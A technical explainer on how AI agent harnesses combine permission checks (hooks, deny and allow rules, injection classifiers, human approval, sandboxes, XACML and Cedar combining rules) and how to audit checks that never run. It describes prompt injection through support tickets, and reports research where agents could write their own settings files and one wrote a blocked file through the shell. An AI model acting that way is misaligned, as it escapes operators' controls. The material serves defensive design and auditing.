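# Layered Permission Checks for AI Agent Tools, and How to Audit the Checks That Never Run

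## What stands between an agent's request and a tool

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that read a file, query a database, send a message or move money. The model only produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, a request to use a named tool with particular arguments. A program called the agent harness receives the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Most safeguards against harmful requests act after the model outputs the request and before the tool takes effect.

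Builders rarely rely on a single safeguard between an agent's request and a tool. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists what the makers of coding agents document: sandboxing, permission profiles, approvals, hooks and automatic review for OpenAI's Codex, and a similar mixture for Anthropic's Claude Code. A check is any component that can return a verdict on a tool call, such as a line in a settings file, a second model or a person. The verdict can be to permit the call, deny it, ask someone else or abstain. A check that breaks returns an error. A layer is a group of checks at the same point on the path from request to tool.

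A check can stay configured for months but run on very few calls. Many harnesses stop checking a call once one check has decided whether to allow it, and some actions never reach the check.

### One refund, five checks

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent. It reads tickets, looks up orders and can call a tool named `issue_refund`, with an order number, an amount and a reason. The shop has put five checks in front of that tool, and its harness consults them in this order:

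| Check | What the shop set it to do | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument-checking hook | Deny if the amount is not a positive number or exceeds what the customer paid | The developers of the agent |
| Deny rules | Deny any refund above $500 | The finance team |
| Allow rules | Permit refunds of up to $50 | The support team |
| Injection classifier | Deny if text the agent has read seems to contain planted instructions | The security team |
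| Human approval | Permit or deny whatever is left | The supervisor on shift |

A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the model requests a $40 refund. The hook accepts the amount, no deny rule matches, and an allow rule does, so the harness issues the refund without running the classifier or the supervisor. If the ticket is honest, the shop loses nothing by skipping them. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that follows instructions injected into a ticket and discloses account data. If the lamp ticket contained such an instruction, the one check meant to detect it would not have processed the ticket.

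### The checks, in the order a call meets them

A hook is custom code that the harness runs at a fixed point. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, in the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the machinery of Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name, its arguments, the session's identifier and the working directory. The application's developer writes the hook, or someone adds a shell command to a settings file. Because a hook is ordinary code, it can look things up (the shop's hook has to query the order database to find what the customer paid), and it can also rewrite the arguments before the tool receives them. A hook that returns an empty answer neither approves nor blocks the call. By default, a hook that crashes lets the call go on to the normal permission checks, while a hook that exceeds its time limit blocks the call. Developers can set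 a hook to block on a crash as well.

Deny and allow rules are configuration lines that match a tool's name and sometimes a pattern in its arguments. Claude Code also has ask rules, which Anthropic places between the two, and these require confirmation for each matching call. Developers pass rules in as options, projects keep them in settings files, and organisations can impose their own managed rules. The University of Vermont tells users in its Claude Code guide that they cannot re-allow what a managed deny rule forbids.

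The two main kinds of rule are deny rules, which forbid a call, and allow rules, which only approve a call in advance and leave every unlisted tool available. Anthropic warns developers that in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, an agent with only `Read` on its allowed list can still run shell commands and edit files. That mode is one of several that set a session's baseline. Anthropic notes that deny rules apply in all of them, but allow rules have no effect when the mode already bypasses prompts.

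Most rules also don't take into account what happened earlier in the session. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the database, and that ordinary access control cannot distinguish this use of the two permissions from an innocent one.

A company with many agents may prefer to keep its policies in one place instead of spreading them across settings files. It can use a policy engine, a separate service that checks each proposed call against central policies and is usually controlled by the operator, not by whoever built the agent. Yuan, Su and Zhao built one in *AEGIS* (2026). Their gateway extracts every string from a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares the strings with 22 patterns for things like SQL injection and access to sensitive files. It then validates the call against the operator's policies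 and returns allow, block or pending. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they assembled from documented techniques, and it wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate database queries with an "or" condition. The perfect score is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has catalogued yet, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because a pattern matcher should do well on documented patterns.

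Kaptein and colleagues propose an engine that would use more context. It would take the agent's identity, the steps taken so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and return a probability that the step violates a policy. It could connect a refund with an odd ticket the agent had read a minute before. Their paper describes a framework but reports no experimental results.

Lookups and patterns are poor ways to tell whether a ticket has steered the agent. Builders use a guardrail for this, which is a check that evaluates content or behaviour, often with a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests before they run. The developer chooses the mode and, in the TypeScript version of the SDK, can attach a short note about an earlier tool result for the classifier to use.

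*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model-based monitors of Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both monitors receive the text of the action under review, and Codex's also receives tool output and the agent's own justification, so an attacker who can influence the agent can influence what the monitor reads. Li and colleagues fed each monitor five kinds of failing reply, from malformed text to a dropped connection. All ten combinations blocked the action, though only after one to three minutes of retries. They did not try to write text that would win approval for a harmful action, so how easily someone could do so remains an open question.

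Calls that no earlier check has decided go to a person, or to code that stands in for one. In the Claude Agent SDK, this is a callback named `canUseTool`, which the developer writes. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a callback of the same name that receives the tool's name, its input and the permission context, and handles only requests that the rules and the mode have not already resolved. In AEGIS, the reviewer gets a dashboard with the tool's name, the full arguments and the risk signals, and the agent pauses for up to five minutes to wait for a decision. The shop's supervisor would see an order number, an amount and a reason, but would see the ticket only if someone had chosen to display it. However, Kaptein and colleagues doubt that a reviewer shown a large amount of context under time pressure does more than rubber-stamp the request.

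Finally, the sandbox limits what a running process can touch. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask, and the sandbox enforces limits on the first at the operating system level. According to the University of Vermont, the kernel applies the file limits of Claude Code's sandbox to shell commands and all their child processes, whatever a command does, but those limits do not cover the built-in tool for reading files. A sandbox restricts file paths and network connections and has no access to the ticket or the reason for the call. It would do little for the shop, because the money moves on a payment provider's server. The nearest equivalent would be a spending cap on the refund tool's credential.

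### Deciding and enforcing

The enforcement point is where a component acts on a verdict. In AEGIS, the gateway decides whether a tool call may run, and a library inside the agent's process enforces that decision. The library intercepts the call, sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway, and suspends execution until it receives an answer. If the library let calls run while it waited, the gateway's verdicts could not prevent them, even if they were correct.

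Some decisions in real configurations cannot block a call. A hook in the Claude Agent SDK can return an asynchronous answer, which lets the harness continue at once while the hook finishes its logging. The hook can then no longer block the call. An auditor who reads only the hook's code might find a sensible test for oversized refunds and wrongly conclude that it protects the shop. Similarly, an instruction in the system prompt never to refund more than $500 makes an oversized request less likely, but it does not stop the request if the model makes it anyway.

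The system must also settle whose decision the enforcement point carries out. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish five layers of principals: the human user, the operator, the agent, its sub-agents, and the service that the tool reaches. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and an operator may expose tools that a given user has no right to use. They therefore argue that the system should authorize each invocation when it happens, rather than rely on a broad credential granted when the agent started.

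### Three requirements from 1972

The standard for a trustworthy enforcement point is older than the personal computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. He separated the authorization mechanism, which represents what each user may do, from a reference monitor, which validates every reference that a running program makes to data, programs or devices. He set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement the monitor:

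- The system must always invoke it. Anderson extended this to the operating system itself, which on most machines of the time ran with memory protection suspended or set to allow it everything.
- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can certify a mechanism that someone may have altered.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it is correct. Operating systems already ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate one as a whole.

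The three requirements are still in use, though the original machines are not. NIST's *general reference monitor concept* now covers any mechanism that enforces a constraint. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a US federal security control that contains all three requirements, although none of the standard baselines shown there includes that control.

Li and colleagues applied the requirements to defences for agents. Rules in a prompt failed all three, because the model may ignore them, injected text may override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance. Hooks passed the first two and partly met the third; a host sandbox passed all three. Their own experiments make that table look generous to hooks. With permission prompts bypassed, the agents in all three command-line tools they tested, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, could write to their own settings files, and settings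 files are one of the places from which Claude Code loads hooks. (Li and colleagues showed that the files are writable, not that a tool adopts the change.)

Whether a check is always invoked also depends on which tool the agent uses. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the workspace, but its shell tool does not apply that check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

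### Why a check may return no verdict

An unevaluated check is a configured check that the harness never called for a given action. A hook that ran but returned no decision is not unevaluated, and neither is a classifier that timed out, because the harness called both. A check can go unevaluated for three reasons.

A check may not run because an earlier one has already decided the request, as happened with the classifier and the supervisor in the $40 refund. Anthropic warns developers that a call approved by an allow rule skips the `canUseTool` callback, so any permission checks they put there are silently bypassed. A call that matches a deny rule also never reaches the callback. Whether skipping the later checks could have changed the outcome depends on the combining rule, which turns several verdicts into one decision.

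The action may also have bypassed the check. AEGIS does not cover calls that an agent makes outside the instrumented library. If the shop's agent had a shell and could read the payment provider's key, it could send the refund request directly with a short script. The harness would then record a shell command but no call to `issue_refund`. Under the definition of coverage in *guardscope* (2026), an action counts as checked only if its channel crosses an enforcement point.

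A routing rule may also have exempted the call. Hooks in the Claude Agent SDK have a matcher, a pattern that selects the tools they apply to. In Anthropic's example, a hook with the matcher `Write|Edit` protects `.env` files, which contain secrets. If the agent writes to one of these files with a shell command, the harness reaches the point where hooks run but skips this hook because its matcher doesn't include the shell tool. The shop would have the same problem if its developers added a second tool, `issue_store_credit`, and forgot to include it in the hook's matcher.

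These problems need different repairs. A check that is skipped because an earlier one decides first may need a different position in the order, an uncovered route needs an enforcement point or a block, and an exemption needs an edit to one line of configuration. An auditor can't tell from a list of installed checks which of these problems exists, if any, and needs to find out which actions the harness sent to each check. Suppose the shop's classifier flagged nothing in a month with 10,000 refunds, but allow rules settled 9,700 of them without it. Its clean record covers only the other 300, all above $50, and an attacker who knew about the limit would have stayed below it.

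## Choosing how the verdicts of several checks are combined

The combining rule determines which checks run and which verdict takes effect. The shop's classifier never ran on 9,700 refunds because the harness stopped at the first check that returned a definite verdict. Another harness might have run the classifier anyway and let a deny from it override the allow rule's permit.

Most names for combining rules come from XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard for writing access policies. The OASIS consortium, which maintains it, published a draft of version 4.0 in September 2024. An XACML rule or policy can return permit, deny, not applicable (it doesn't cover the call) or an error, which XACML calls `Indeterminate`. XACML has no "ask" verdict, but a harness can ask a person and treat the answer as another check's permit or deny.

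### The rules and their truth table

- **Deny-overrides:** a single deny settles the decision. If nobody denies, an error outranks a permit, and a permit outranks having no opinion.
- **Permit-overrides:** a single permit settles the decision. If nobody permits, an error outranks a deny.
- **First-applicable:** the harness runs the checks in order and adopts the first verdict other than "not applicable". An error also ends the evaluation.
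- **Deny-unless-permit:** a single permit gives permit, and everything else gives deny, including errors and a stack with no opinion at all.

The table applies these rules to two checks. It uses one kind of error, as does *Combining algorithms*, from the authorization vendor Axiomatics. The last column is for Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Verdicts of the two checks | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Deny-unless-permit | Cedar |
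|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| permit, permit | permit | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| permit, deny | deny | permit | whichever comes first | permit | deny |
| permit, not applicable | permit | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| permit, error | error | permit | whichever comes first | permit | permit |
| deny, deny | deny | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| deny, not applicable | deny | deny | deny | deny | deny |
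| deny, error | deny | error | whichever comes first | deny | deny |
| not applicable, not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | deny | deny |
| not applicable, error | error | error | error | deny | deny |
| error, error | error | error | error | deny | deny |

Under deny-unless-permit, a deny has the same effect as no verdict, so no deny rule can block a call that another check permits. The name sounds like the strictest of the four, so a builder may choose it without realizing this. OASIS recommends it mainly for the top level of a policy, where it guarantees a definite answer.

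Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` policy matches it. Otherwise, it permits the request if any `permit` policy matches, and denies it if none does. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* summarizes this as "Default deny, forbid wins, no ordering". AWS also uses Cedar for agents in its AgentCore service, where a policy's conditions can refer to the parameters of a tool call, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. An XACML author can get almost the same behavior by placing a deny-overrides group inside a deny-unless-permit policy. The two differ when one check permits and another check, which might have denied, hits an error.

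### When the harness may stop early

Suppose a stack has *n* checks, and write *v*₁ to *vₙ* for the verdicts they would return if the harness ran them all. Assume for now that running or skipping one check doesn't change what the others return. Under deny-overrides, stopping at the first deny is always correct:

1. The harness has run the first *k* checks, and *vₖ* is a deny.
2. The remaining verdicts are unknown and could be any mixture of permits, denies, errors and "not applicable".
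3. Whatever they are, the full list contains a deny, because it contains *vₖ*.
4. Deny-overrides gives deny for every list that contains a deny, so running the other checks would have led to the same decision.

The same argument fails for a permit:

1. The harness has run the first *k* checks without a deny or an error, and *vₖ* is a permit.
2. If all the remaining checks have no opinion, the correct decision is permit.
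3. If one of them would deny, the correct decision is deny.
4. The harness can't tell these cases apart without running the remaining checks, so a harness that stops here will sometimes permit a call that its own rule forbids.

Stopping at a permit can turn a deny or an error into a permit, but it can't turn a permit into a deny.

*The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) makes the asymmetry easy to see by writing each verdict as a pair of numbers. The first is for deny and the second for permit, where 1 is definite, ½ is an error and 0 is nothing. A deny is [1, 0], a permit is [0, 1] and "not applicable" is [0, 0]. The combined verdict pairs the largest first number with the largest second number. Deny-overrides returns deny once the first number reaches 1, and no later verdict can lower it. A permit brings the second number to 1 but leaves the first at 0, so a later check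 can still raise the first.

Under deny-overrides, a harness may therefore stop at a permit only if none of the remaining checks can deny. It can skip further allow rules, but not a classifier. Under permit-overrides, the harness can stop at a permit, but stopping at a deny might refuse a call that a later check would have allowed. First-applicable stops at any definite verdict by definition, so the skipped checks could not have changed its decision, but safety depends on the order of the checks. If a harness is documented as using deny-overrides but its code stops at the first permit, it is actually using first-applicable.

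When the harness skips a check after a deny, the operator therefore doesn't find out whether the check would have agreed or whether it still works. Skipping a check after an early permit may reduce safety if someone installed that check as a veto.

Other combining rules need more verdicts before the decision is settled. PingAuthorize, a commercial authorization server, has one based on weights. According to Ping Identity's *Combining algorithms*, it adds a rule's weight to a total for a permit, subtracts it for a deny, divides the total by the number of rules and compares the result with a threshold. Permits can outweigh a deny, so a harness that stopped at the first deny could get the decision wrong. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) describes a majority rule that permits a request only if more than half of the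 policies do, so one deny can be outvoted there too.

The proof also covers only one call at a time. Agents can send several tool calls in a batch, and denying one call doesn't determine the verdicts on the others. In December 2009, a contributor to an OASIS mailing list warned that returning "deny" for a whole batch at the first deny would not generally be safe unless the policy author and the developer of the enforcement point had agreed on it. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service with a third answer, `skip`, which it returns only in batches that use short-circuit conditions.

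### The $40 refund under each rule

Suppose the ticket about the broken lamp contains a planted instruction. The hook accepts the amount and returns no opinion, no deny rule matches, and the allow rule permits the refund, but the classifier would deny it.

| Combining rule | Checks the harness runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Hook, deny rules, allow rules, classifier | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Hook, deny rules, allow rules | Permit |
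| First-applicable | Hook, deny rules, allow rules | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Hook, deny rules, allow rules | Permit |
| Cedar | All policies, with the classifier's result supplied in the request | Deny |

Cedar policies read only the request and stored data, so the shop would have to run the classifier before every authorization request to supply its result. An allow rule could therefore never cause the harness to skip the classifier.

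Three combining rules permit the refund and skip the same two checks, but the shop can't fix them all in the same way. If it moves the classifier ahead of the allow rules, first-applicable denies the refund. Permit-overrides and deny-unless-permit would run the classifier and get a deny, but then continue to the allow rule and permit the refund. Under those two combining rules, the classifier can't stop a refund of $50 or less, wherever it is placed. An auditor who counted only how often the classifier ran would see a large improvement after the move, even though the shop would still pay the same refunds.

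Deny-overrides catches the planted instruction, but if the shop applies it to all five checks, the allow rules save no work. When an honest customer asks for a $40 refund, the allow rule's permit isn't final, because the supervisor could still deny the refund. The harness would have to send the supervisor every refund that no earlier check had denied, up to 10,000 a month.

XACML solves this by letting policies contain other policies, each with its own combining rule. The shop could put the first four checks into a deny-overrides group and then apply first-applicable to the group and the supervisor. The group would permit a legitimate $40 refund without involving the supervisor and deny a refund with a planted instruction. It would neither permit nor deny a clean $120 refund, which would go to the supervisor. The classifier would run on nearly all refunds instead of on 300 of them.

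Axiomatics has a combining rule for a similar purpose, `onPermitApplySecond`. It runs a second policy only if the first one permits, and then returns the second policy's decision. If the allow rules came first and the classifier second, a match in the allow rules would make the harness run the classifier instead of skipping it. The classifier would need to return a permit for clean text, because if it returned "no opinion", that would be the combined result.

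### What an error counts as

In the nested version, if a classifier breaks during a $40 refund, the group has one permit and one error to combine. Whether the refund should go ahead depends on what the classifier would have returned, and XACML versions have handled this case differently.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that version 2.0 could deny a request that should be permitted, because deny-overrides treated an error from a whole policy as a deny. In their example, one policy contains a deny rule that doesn't apply and a permit rule that produces an error, while a second policy permits the request. Version 2.0 denies it. Without the error, the permit rule would either have permitted the request or not applied, and the correct decision is permit in both cases.

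The 4.0 draft avoids this by labelling each error with the verdicts the check might have returned. A broken permit rule returns `Indeterminate{P}`, a broken deny rule returns `Indeterminate{D}`, and a policy that could have returned either verdict returns `Indeterminate{DP}`. Under deny-overrides, a permit outranks `Indeterminate{P}` but not the other two, so the example now ends in a permit. The shop's classifier can only return a deny or no verdict, so its failure counts as a possible deny, and the group returns an error.

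Li, Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of XACML enforcement point, which handle that error differently. A deny-based enforcement point fails closed, treating errors and "not applicable" as a deny, while a permit-based one fails open, treating both as a permit. The standard doesn't define what a base enforcement point does in either case.

An error can also prevent a later check from denying the call. If the first check returns an error and the second would deny, deny-overrides continues past the error and denies. First-applicable stops at the error without running the second check, and a permit-based enforcement point then carries out the call. Builders who use first-applicable should therefore pair it with an enforcement point that fails closed, particularly if any later check is a veto.

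Cedar ignores any policy that fails and decides using the rest. Its designers considered denying every request in which a policy fails, but rejected the idea because adding one faulty policy to 100 working ones might make an application refuse everything. Cedar's response lists the policies that failed, and the application can use the list to reach a different decision. Ignoring failed policies is still the only mode in version 4.11.0, although the developers debated others, according to a comment in the code.

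One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example of this danger. One policy permits connections to all endpoints, and another forbids connections to the admin endpoint unless the request's `viaAdminNetwork` field is true. When a call comes from outside the admin network, the application omits the field instead of setting it to false. The missing field causes an error in the `forbid` policy, so Cedar skips that policy and lets the caller connect to the admin endpoint. Under the XACML draft, the same pair of policies would return an error, and a deny-based enforcement point would refuse the connection.

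Default deny limits the damage, because a broken `forbid` policy only matters if some `permit` policy also matches. A broad permit with narrow exceptions is most at risk, and it is also a convenient way to configure an agent. One Cloud Please recommends either declaring a schema, so that Cedar can warn about fields that may be missing, or having the policy test whether the field exists.

These failures at least leave a trace in Cedar's response. A check that doesn't run can't return an error, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months. One Cloud Please gives an example within a single policy, which permits a login from the primary site or by an emergency account. The attribute that identifies emergency accounts is misspelled. As long as people log in from the primary site, Cedar never evaluates the second half of the condition, so the fault appears only when somebody needs the emergency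 account. The shop could have the same problem with a classifier whose access key has expired, because a refund that a deny rule stops before the classifier runs looks the same as it would with a working classifier.

### Counters and other state

The proof assumed that skipping a check doesn't affect anything else. This holds for Cedar policies, which cannot change an application's state. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that evaluation order never affects Cedar's decision, and notes that an engine can evaluate the policies in parallel. Hooks are ordinary code, so they may change state, and the order in which they run may affect the decision.

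Suppose the shop adds a hook that counts refund attempts and locks the session after five, but runs it after the deny rules. A hijacked agent requests $600 twenty times. The deny rules refuse each request, so the harness skips the counter and the count stays at zero. The agent then requests $45, and the session is still open. Running the counter would not have changed the first twenty decisions, but it would have locked the session before the $45 request. The shop could avoid this by counting every refund attempt on arrival, before any check can decide it.

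### Duties attached to a verdict

A verdict may carry an obligation, an action the enforcement point must take when it carries out the decision, such as alerting someone or writing an audit entry. Suppose the shop's deny rules notify finance, while a deny from the classifier alerts the security team and quarantines the ticket. An instruction planted in a ticket leads the agent to request a $600 refund. The deny rules refuse it and notify finance of an oversized refund, so the harness never runs the classifier. The security team isn't alerted, and the ticket stays in the queue, where the next agent can read it.

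The committee behind XACML has known about this problem since version 1.0. In early 2003 Satoshi Hada of IBM asked, in *Comments and questions on Obligations (Appendix C.1,C.2, and C.3)*, whether an engine using deny-overrides should return both sets of obligations or only one when two policies with different obligations deny the same request. Anne Anderson of Sun Microsystems answered, in a reply preserved in Hada (2003), *Reviewed os 1.0 Draft 3*, that the engine returns obligations only from policies it has evaluated, and that it need not evaluate the second policy after the first has denied. She explained that the committee had deliberately made a predictable set of obligations "a secondary consideration to efficiency of evaluation", and that anyone who needed a consistent set would have to define a new combining rule.

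Hada accepted the reasoning but asked whether it made conformance tests for obligations difficult to write. Which obligations are correct depends on an order that the standard doesn't specify. The issue came up again in OASIS's *combining algorithm paper* (2011), where a committee member observed that the same request, submitted twice, could return different obligations.

Hal Lockhart, who chaired the committee, reopened the question in OASIS's *Issues Relating to Obligations* (March 2013). He described himself as "firmly in the optimized evaluation camp", but asked whether authors could force an engine to evaluate every policy through their choice of combining rule. Erik Rissanen replied that they could. Deny-overrides can't stop at a permit, so it collects all the obligations attached to permits, and permit-overrides collects those attached to denies.

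Rissanen's method follows from the short-circuit result, but it ties the choice of obligations to the choice of which decision takes precedence. Mohammad Jafari objected in his reply to the OASIS committee. He described a couple, Alice and Bob, who had counselling together and later separated. Either's consent is enough to release the counselling notes to Alice's new psychologist, which calls for permit-overrides. Bob's consent, however, comes with an obligation to remove his name and address. If the engine evaluates Alice's consent first, it stops and the notes are released with Bob's details in them. Deny-overrides would collect Bob's obligation, but it would also let either of them block the release. Jafari called Rissanen's method "tricking" the decision engine and thought policy authors should be able to set the two separately.

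Others on the committee doubted that anything was missing. In the thread *Minutes 7 March TC Meeting* (OASIS, 2013), David Chadwick argued that if the combining rule is permit-overrides and one policy grants access without conditions, the conditions in the other policies are irrelevant. On that view, Bob's obligation is not lost, because the combining rule never gave it any force. Authors who wanted something else needed new combining rules, such as a permit-overrides that enforces every obligation. Rich Levinson replied to Lockhart with a case that is hard to defend on either view. If one rule charges a customer $10 and another charges $500, a customer who satisfies both will pay one amount or the other depending on how the engine optimizes. Lockhart held that a standard can leave a result open without being ambiguous. He recalled that the committee had once regarded obligations as "a sort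 of frill", and he thought that any change to evaluation would have to wait for version 4.0.

An implementer from the software company ViewDS told the OASIS committee about a solution he had built. His system first reaches a decision with the usual short cuts. It then submits the request and the decision to a second set of policies that contain only obligations, combined so that the engine evaluates all of them. It can raise an alert whenever someone tries to reach a protected resource, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This suits an agent harness well, because an alert no longer depends on which check settled the call. In the shop, though, quarantining the ticket depends on what the classifier finds, so a second pass would still have to run the classifier.

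The 4.0 draft keeps the old behaviour. It now calls obligations and optional advice "notices", and it forbids an engine to return notices from policies it hasn't evaluated. If the set of notices must not vary, the draft recommends a deterministic combining rule such as ordered-deny-overrides, which evaluates policies in the order the author listed them. This makes the set repeatable but doesn't make it complete. The draft's procedure still returns at the first deny, so the shop's security team would miss the alert every time instead of some of the time.

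An obligation can also change the verdict of its own rule. Under the draft, if the engine fails to compute a value that the obligation needs, the whole rule returns an error. A mistake in the wording of an alert could therefore make a deny rule return an error instead of a deny. If another check permits the call and the enforcement point fails open, the call then goes through.

### Running every check anyway

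By default, PingAuthorize uses short-circuit evaluation, stopping as soon as it has a decision, but administrators can choose an option called "Evaluate All" to make it continue through the remaining rules. Ping Identity's example is a bank with four rules combined under deny-overrides. The rules deny transactions above $10,000, from an unusual location, from a new device and at an unusual time, respectively. If a $12,000 transfer breaks all four, the default setting stops at the first rule and records one reason, while Evaluate All lets an analyst see all four.

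Ping Identity states that the option doesn't affect the final decision. If the shop used it with first-applicable, the harness would run the classifier on the $40 refund, record its deny and still issue the refund. The security team could find the deny in the log afterwards, but to stop the payment the shop would need a different combining rule or a different order of checks.

Some checks take much longer than others. AWS reports that developers typically see Cedar answer in under a millisecond even with hundreds of policies, so there is little reason to skip any of them. Suppose the shop's deny rules refuse 200 refunds a month. Running a half-second classifier on all of them would add 100 seconds a month, but a supervisor who spent two minutes on each would lose more than six hours reviewing refunds that the rules had already refused. An attacker could also make the classifier expensive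 to run by having an agent send thousands of requests that are certain to fail.

Under deny-overrides, the harness can refuse a call as soon as one check denies it and run the remaining checks in the background, because they can't change the answer. This is a form of shadow evaluation, in which a check's verdict is recorded but doesn't affect the action. If a check permits the call, the harness still has to wait for every other check that could deny it.

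Side effects are harder to deal with than time. The extra checks may increase counters, send alerts or put requests in front of a person. If a harness carried out every duty they returned, Levinson's customer would pay both the $10 and the $500. Ping Identity's assurance about the final decision also holds only for rules without memory, since a counter that now includes denied calls may lock a session that would otherwise have stayed open. Counting denied calls would improve the shop's attempt counter, but it would cause a limit on paid refunds to start refusing honest customers. Builders who want every verdict should therefore separate the part of a check that judges a call from the part that acts on the result, and run only the first part after the decision is settled.

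Evaluate All can also skip configured rules. PingAuthorize still evaluates a rule only when the request matches the rule's target, the condition that selects which requests the rule applies to. Similarly, an instruction to run all applicable checks wouldn't run the shop's hook for a tool missing from the hook's matcher.

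## Working out which checks run, and in what order

Makers of agent harnesses seldom name the rule they use to combine verdicts. They publish an order of steps, and a builder has to work out from it which verdicts end the evaluation and which checks the harness then skips. That order can change between releases and can differ between two packages from the same vendor, so a trace is valid only for the package and version it was made on.

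### A procedure for tracing the order

1. Pin the version. Record the release of the harness, the language of its SDK and the date of the documentation, and keep a copy of the page.
2. List the checks that the harness loads, including any that come from plugins or from the organisation's central settings. Note what input each check receives.
3. Write down the documented order.
4. Mark every exit. For each verdict a step can return, note whether the call runs, stops, moves to the next step or jumps to a later one.
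5. Draw a table with a row for each configuration and a column for each check. Enter "always" if the harness asks the check about every call in that row, "never asked" if every such call leaves earlier, and "sometimes" if it depends on the arguments or on an earlier verdict.

Listing the checks takes time because a line in a settings file may have no effect. In Claude Code, a rule written as `Write(secrets/**)` matches no call, since the harness checks all file writes against `Edit` rules. Claude Code also ignores an allow rule that consists only of `*`. According to Anthropic, it also skips any rule in a settings file that names a tool from an MCP server and adds a condition in parentheses. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect tools to agents.) Claude Code reports the skipped rule in a dialog when an interactive session starts and in the output of `claude doctor`,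 so the operator of an unattended agent could easily miss it. An ignored rule is most serious when it is a deny rule, because the agent can then use a tool that everyone believes is blocked, whereas an ignored allow rule only causes some extra prompts.

### The Claude Agent SDK in November 2026

Suppose the shop builds its support agent on the Claude Agent SDK and offers `issue_refund` through an MCP server. The shop's five checks don't match the SDK's steps one to one. A deny rule can compare a parameter with a fixed value or a wildcard pattern, but it can't test whether an amount exceeds $500, and an allow rule can't test an MCP tool's amount at all. The shop therefore writes one `PreToolUse` hook, which runs before a tool call. The hook checks the amount, enforces the $500 limit, runs the injection classifier and returns "allow" for clean refunds of up to $50. It returns no decision for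 any other refund it doesn't deny, and the supervisor then answers through the `canUseTool` callback.

Anthropic documents six steps. The table marks the exits.

| Step | Calls that leave here | Calls that go on |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | A deny blocks the call | All others, including those the hook allowed |
| Deny rules | A match blocks the call | All others |
| Ask rules | A match sends the call straight to the callback, or blocks it in `dontAsk` mode | All others |
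| Permission mode | `bypassPermissions` runs nearly every call; `acceptEdits` runs file operations inside the working directories | All calls in `default` and `dontAsk` modes |
| Allow rules | A match runs the call; so does a call that needs no approval, such as reading a file in a working directory | All others |
| `canUseTool` callback | The callback's answer decides; `dontAsk` mode blocks the call without asking | None |

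When a hook returns "allow", the harness still compares the call with the deny rules and the ask rules, and runs it without a prompt only if neither matches. Anthropic's stated reason is that deny rules take precedence, including those that an organisation sets in its managed settings. A project can supply its own hooks, so if a hook's "allow" ended the evaluation, a short script in a repository could override a company-wide ban. In the shop, finance could add an ask rule for the refund tool during an audit, and the supervisor would then see even the $40 refunds that the hook had allowed. A hook's deny, however, does end the evaluation. If the hook exits with code 2, the harness stops the call before it reads any rules.

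CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, which covers another coding agent, uses the same vocabulary but leaves unclear whether a hook can override a deny rule. It puts hooks in a phase before the deny rules and lets a `PreToolUse` hook "directly allow" a call, but it also gives deny rules the highest priority. A builder would have to try a call that the hook allows and a deny rule matches to see whether it runs.

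Calls to a tool that a developer pre-approves by name normally never reach the callback, because the harness checks the allow rules one step earlier and runs any call that matches. If the support team put the refund tool in `allowed_tools` to reduce prompts, the shop would pay refunds between $50 and $500 without sending them to the supervisor. The harness still sends a call to the callback, before checking the allow rules, if the call matches an ask rule or the MCP server marks the tool as requiring user interaction. In the TypeScript SDK, a developer can also mark a custom tool `always_ask`, which no allow rule can satisfy. That marking is weaker than an ask rule because Claude Code can still approve the tool in `bypassPermissions` mode before the callback runs.

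`allowed_tools` doesn't restrict `bypassPermissions`. The harness checks the mode before the allow rules, so it approves an unlisted tool without consulting the list. Moving the list ahead of the mode wouldn't help, because an unlisted call would match nothing, continue to the mode and run. A developer who wants to block particular tools in this mode needs `disallowed_tools`. One who wants to permit only a few tools can combine `allowed_tools` with `dontAsk` mode, which denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user. Calls that need no approval, such as read-only shell commands, still run even if they aren't listed, so this combination isn't a complete whitelist.

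The next table applies the fifth step of the procedure. It assumes that the hook's matcher covers the tool, that the hook returned no decision, and that no deny rule matches. It also assumes that no ask rule matches, except in the last row.

| Configuration and call | Hook | Deny rules | Ask rules | Allow rules | Callback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `default`, refund tool not listed | always | always | always | always | always |
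| `default`, refund tool in `allowed_tools` | always | always | always | always | never asked |
| `default`, shell command, with `Bash(npm test *)` in `allowed_tools` | always | always | always | always | sometimes |
| `acceptEdits`, file edit | always | always | always | sometimes | sometimes |
| `dontAsk`, refund tool not listed | always | always | always | always | never asked |
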